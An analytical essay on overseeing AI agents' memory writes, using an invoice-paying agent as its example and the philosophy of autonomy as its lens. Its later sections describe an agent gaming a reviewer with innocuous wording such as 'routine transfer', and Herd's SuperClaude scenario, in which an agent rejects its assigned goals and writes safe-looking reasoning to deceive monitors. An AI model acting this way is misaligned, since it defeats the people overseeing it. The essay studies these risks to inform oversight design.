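Suppose a background job compares 3,000 invoices, finds that forgeries often have an extra space in the file name, and proposes checking such invoices by phone. The reviewer can't think of a reason why a space would matter and leaves the proposal in the queue, where it expires after 30 days. The company loses a useful warning even though the reviewer wasn't careless.

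The more sessions a pattern draws on, the harder it is for one person to confirm in 30 seconds, so review tends to discard the knowledge that people couldn't have found themselves. The company could recover part of it by letting notes that only add a check take effect at once, though this would lead to some pointless phone calls. Patterns that save work by removing a check would still have to wait for review. This drawback will persist because saving work is a major reason companies use agents.

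### Acting on motives that one endorses

On one influential account of self-government, requiring the agent itself to accept each change protects it, even though the requirement might seem restrictive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants this craving not to determine what they do. If they take the drug anyway, they act on a motive they reject, so their will isn't free. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which one they act on.

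If this account applies to the invoice agent, the nightly job's note resembles the craving. The agent pays because of the note, but might reject it if asked whether 40 separate approvals should count as a standing permission. Blocking the note until the agent has considered it would then prevent an outside influence from controlling the agent's actions.

However, the account supports only a weaker limit than a ban on direct writes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* points out that on strict versions of such a view, the origin of an attitude is irrelevant, so even an addict who can't resist the drug is autonomous if they don't object to being addicted. An agent that reads the note and agrees with it would likewise be governing itself, whoever wrote it. A job that rewrote the agent's principles along with its notes could make it endorse almost anything.

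Frankfurt later changed the test to whether a person is satisfied with their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". The new test doesn't solve the problem for agents, because an agent with a skilfully falsified memory would have no reason to feel restless about its motives or resist them.

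Other accounts in the encyclopedia handle this case better. On one, people govern themselves only if they can evaluate their motives by reasoning that others don't directly manipulate. That would rule out a job that alters how the agent reasons, even if the agent approves afterwards. On another, self-government depends on plans that connect a person's actions over time. An agent needs its memory store to have long-term plans at all, so a background job that carries a plan from one week to the next supports the agent's agency, while one that drops the plan by mistake damages it.

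All these accounts concern people, and it is unsettled whether current agents have anything like desires about their desires. An agent can write that it rejects a motive, but the reasons it writes may not be what drives its behavior. The company also wants its invoices paid correctly whether or not the agent governs itself. Frankfurt's account is most useful here as a reason to ask the agent for its view of a proposed note before a person decides, since an objection from the agent could reveal an error.

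### Good responses without deliberation

Nomy Arpaly argues that careful judgment deserves less authority than Frankfurt's approach suggests. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her view that sometimes "an agent is more rational for acting against her better judgment". This happens when the judgment is badly mistaken.

The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which philosophers have discussed at length (Clarke 2020, *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*). Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but his conscience, shaped by a society that accepted slavery, tells him to hand Jim over. When armed men come looking, Huck instead convinces them that the person on his raft is his father and has smallpox. He believes that he has done wrong. Arpaly reads him as responding to good moral reasons that he couldn't have defended, though not every philosopher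 agrees. If Huck had acted only on conclusions he had reasoned his way to, he would have betrayed Jim.

A more general problem is that not everything can go through deliberation. People deliberate for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required deliberating first, each deliberation would require an earlier one, without end. Some processes that nobody decides on must therefore supply the thoughts that deliberation starts with. Likewise, an AI agent can't deliberate about a memory until some process has retrieved it.

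Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay when a retrieval process brings up an old forgery with a similar layout. The agent stops and asks a person, although it can't name a feature that the two invoices share. If the company demanded a written justification for every pause, the agent couldn't stop in cases like this. The reviewer who let the warning about file names expire demanded much the same kind of justification.

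Arpaly's point applies only partly to memory jobs. Huck's response came from knowing Jim, and so from something that mattered. A memory job's habits may come from a reward for paying invoices quickly, in which case they respond to that reward. The company has to test each unreflective process to see whether it responds to good reasons. Arpaly's argument is also about acting, and Huck didn't turn his lie into a policy. An agent could be allowed to stop a payment on a hunch while its memory job still needs approval to store the hunch as a rule.

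### Direct and indirect ways of changing a mind

The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that direct means of changing someone's mind, such as drugs, don't differ morally in themselves from indirect means, such as arguments, though people often feel that drugs are worse. In his view, if a pill and a course of therapy had the same effects and risks, and the person consented to both, the pill's directness would be no reason to object to it.

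On this view, a job that writes to an agent's memory is not wrong in itself. When Anthropic's dreaming job replaced Claude's false note about Mt. Moon, it changed a belief directly and for the better. If an agent reads a supplier's email and comes to trust a new bank account as a result, the change is harmful even though it happened indirectly, through the main reasoning stream. A company that forbids direct writes needs practical grounds, such as being able to see a change and reverse it. Levy's argument applies to agents more easily than Frankfurt's or Arpaly's because it doesn't assume anything about what an agent wants. One remaining difference is that copying a background job to 100 agents is far easier than persuading 100 people.

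According to *Proactive control and agency* (Baston, 2022), Levy holds that people control their behaviour only if they can notice when an influence conflicts with their plans and values. Levy's account, like LIDA, draws on global workspace theory. On this view, a hidden write would be objectionable because the agent could not compare it with the payment rules.

Baston replies that people can also protect themselves from influences they don't notice. A driver who needs petrol may forget to stop, pass the station and then notice and correct the mistake. Another driver keeps the petrol in mind from the start and avoids the mistake. In one of the studies that Baston cites, people who judged photographed faces by age showed signs of racial stereotyping in their brain activity, while people who considered whether the person would like a certain vegetable showed none.

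The equivalent for an agent would be to repeat the payment rule before every payment, so that the agent doesn't have to identify each misleading note. This takes little computation, but people who focus on one thing can miss another. In a well-known experiment, many viewers who were counting the passes in a ball game missed someone in a gorilla suit. An agent that concentrates on the limit of 1,000 euros might similarly overlook a changed account number. Language models don't process text the way people watch a game, so the company would have to compare the agent's errors with and without the reminder.

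### A thought editor or a conscience

Herd asked whether an agent would see the reviews in System 2 alignment as a meddling "thought editor" or as a valued conscience. The agent's behaviour might depend on which view it took, even if the rules and the reviewing model were identical. An agent that treated the review as its own would have reason to supply the evidence against its plan, while one that treated it as interference would have reason to look for wording that would pass, such as "routine transfer".

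Nobody knows yet which attitude capable agents will take, or how much designers can influence it. Explaining refusals and letting the agent contest them might help, but the company shouldn't depend on it.

### Will managed agents lose to unmanaged ones?

An agent that starts a helper usually has reason to keep control of it. If the invoice agent tells a helper to obtain a missing receipt and the head of finance then cancels the purchase, the helper should stop contacting the supplier. The agent might therefore restrict the helper's tools, require reports and keep the ability to shut it down.

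Some people argue that such limits weaken an agent more than they appear to. Blocking a small set of bad actions often requires blocking many useful strategies as well, and an agent whose steps keep failing can't build reliable plans. On this view, agents with fewer limits would outperform more limited ones, and companies would drop their limits one after another to keep up. They prefer agents that cooperate because they value honesty and accept correction, and so need little control.

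Evidence supports part of this. Plan-fixing defences have stopped agents from completing many tasks, and users abandon burdensome limits. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, a sandbox, which is a closed environment where the agent can do little damage, but people have to configure it for each new capability.

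The evidence also suggests the burden depends on the design. In Anthropic's data, auto mode interrupted people less and stopped more dangerous commands than people did. Users can also stop approving each action without giving up control. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual.

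Mistakes also make a company less competitive. Suppose the one-hour nightly review costs the company 50 euros, and each bad note that gets through leads to a forged invoice for 1,800 euros. The review pays for itself if it stops one bad note every 36 nights. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad notes, as Anthropic's testers did, one would have to arrive about every five nights to justify the cost. Competition is therefore most likely to eliminate poor review, which is perhaps also the least worth keeping. The argument that competition will erode limits is stronger when someone other than the company that removed the limit bears the loss. To choose trustworthy helpers, a company would first need a reliable way to identify them.

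### When open reasoning revises the goal

Limits on background processes assume that the main reasoning stream is the safer place for a change to happen. Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, from September 2025, questions this assumption. It imagines SuperClaude, a well-behaved agent that works on long tasks and keeps asking itself why it is doing each part:

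1. It finishes sorting product reviews into real and fake ones, and recalls that the purpose was to judge the product.
2. It recalls that it is judging the product because the user asked for this.
3. It either hands over the result or asks why it does what users ask.

Agents need the first two steps to manage long tasks. Herd expects an agent to hand over the result nearly every time, but doubts that it will do so forever. Training on long tasks penalises a model for abandoning its assignment, but that pressure fades once the model stops abandoning assignments in training, and it may be only just strong enough for the situations that came up during training.

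An agent that takes the last step could reach a harmless conclusion, for example that its goal is to be as helpful as its makers intended. It could also conclude that "helpfulness" has only meant following whatever text came earlier in its context window, or that it can supply its own goals without people. If a program keeps inserting the goal into the agent's context, the agent may come to see this as "attempted mind control". That would undermine reloading the rule file during long conversations.

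Herd thinks monitoring the written reasoning would help but might only postpone the problem, since a capable agent could work out that someone is reading it and write safe-looking justifications. Reasoning might also make goals more stable if it led the agent to rank its goals and protect them. Herd once hoped that an agent would protect the goals it had been given, but now thinks it would probably re-examine them first and then protect whichever goals it settled on.

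Herd is openly unsure about this scenario and knew of no experiment that had tested it directly. The closest one examined whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it. There were also anecdotes about chatbots that claimed, after long conversations, to be conscious and to want to survive.

SuperClaude's conclusion has lasting effects only if it persists after the session. Restrictions on the memory store are therefore still useful if they cover what the main agent writes about its own goals as well as what background jobs write. However, protecting an agent's agency can require different rules from protecting the company. If the invoice agent reflected carefully and wrote "my real purpose is to pay suppliers quickly", it would be endorsing its own motive, as a self-governing agent does on Frankfurt's account. But the head of finance would have as much reason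 to reject that note as one from the nightly job.
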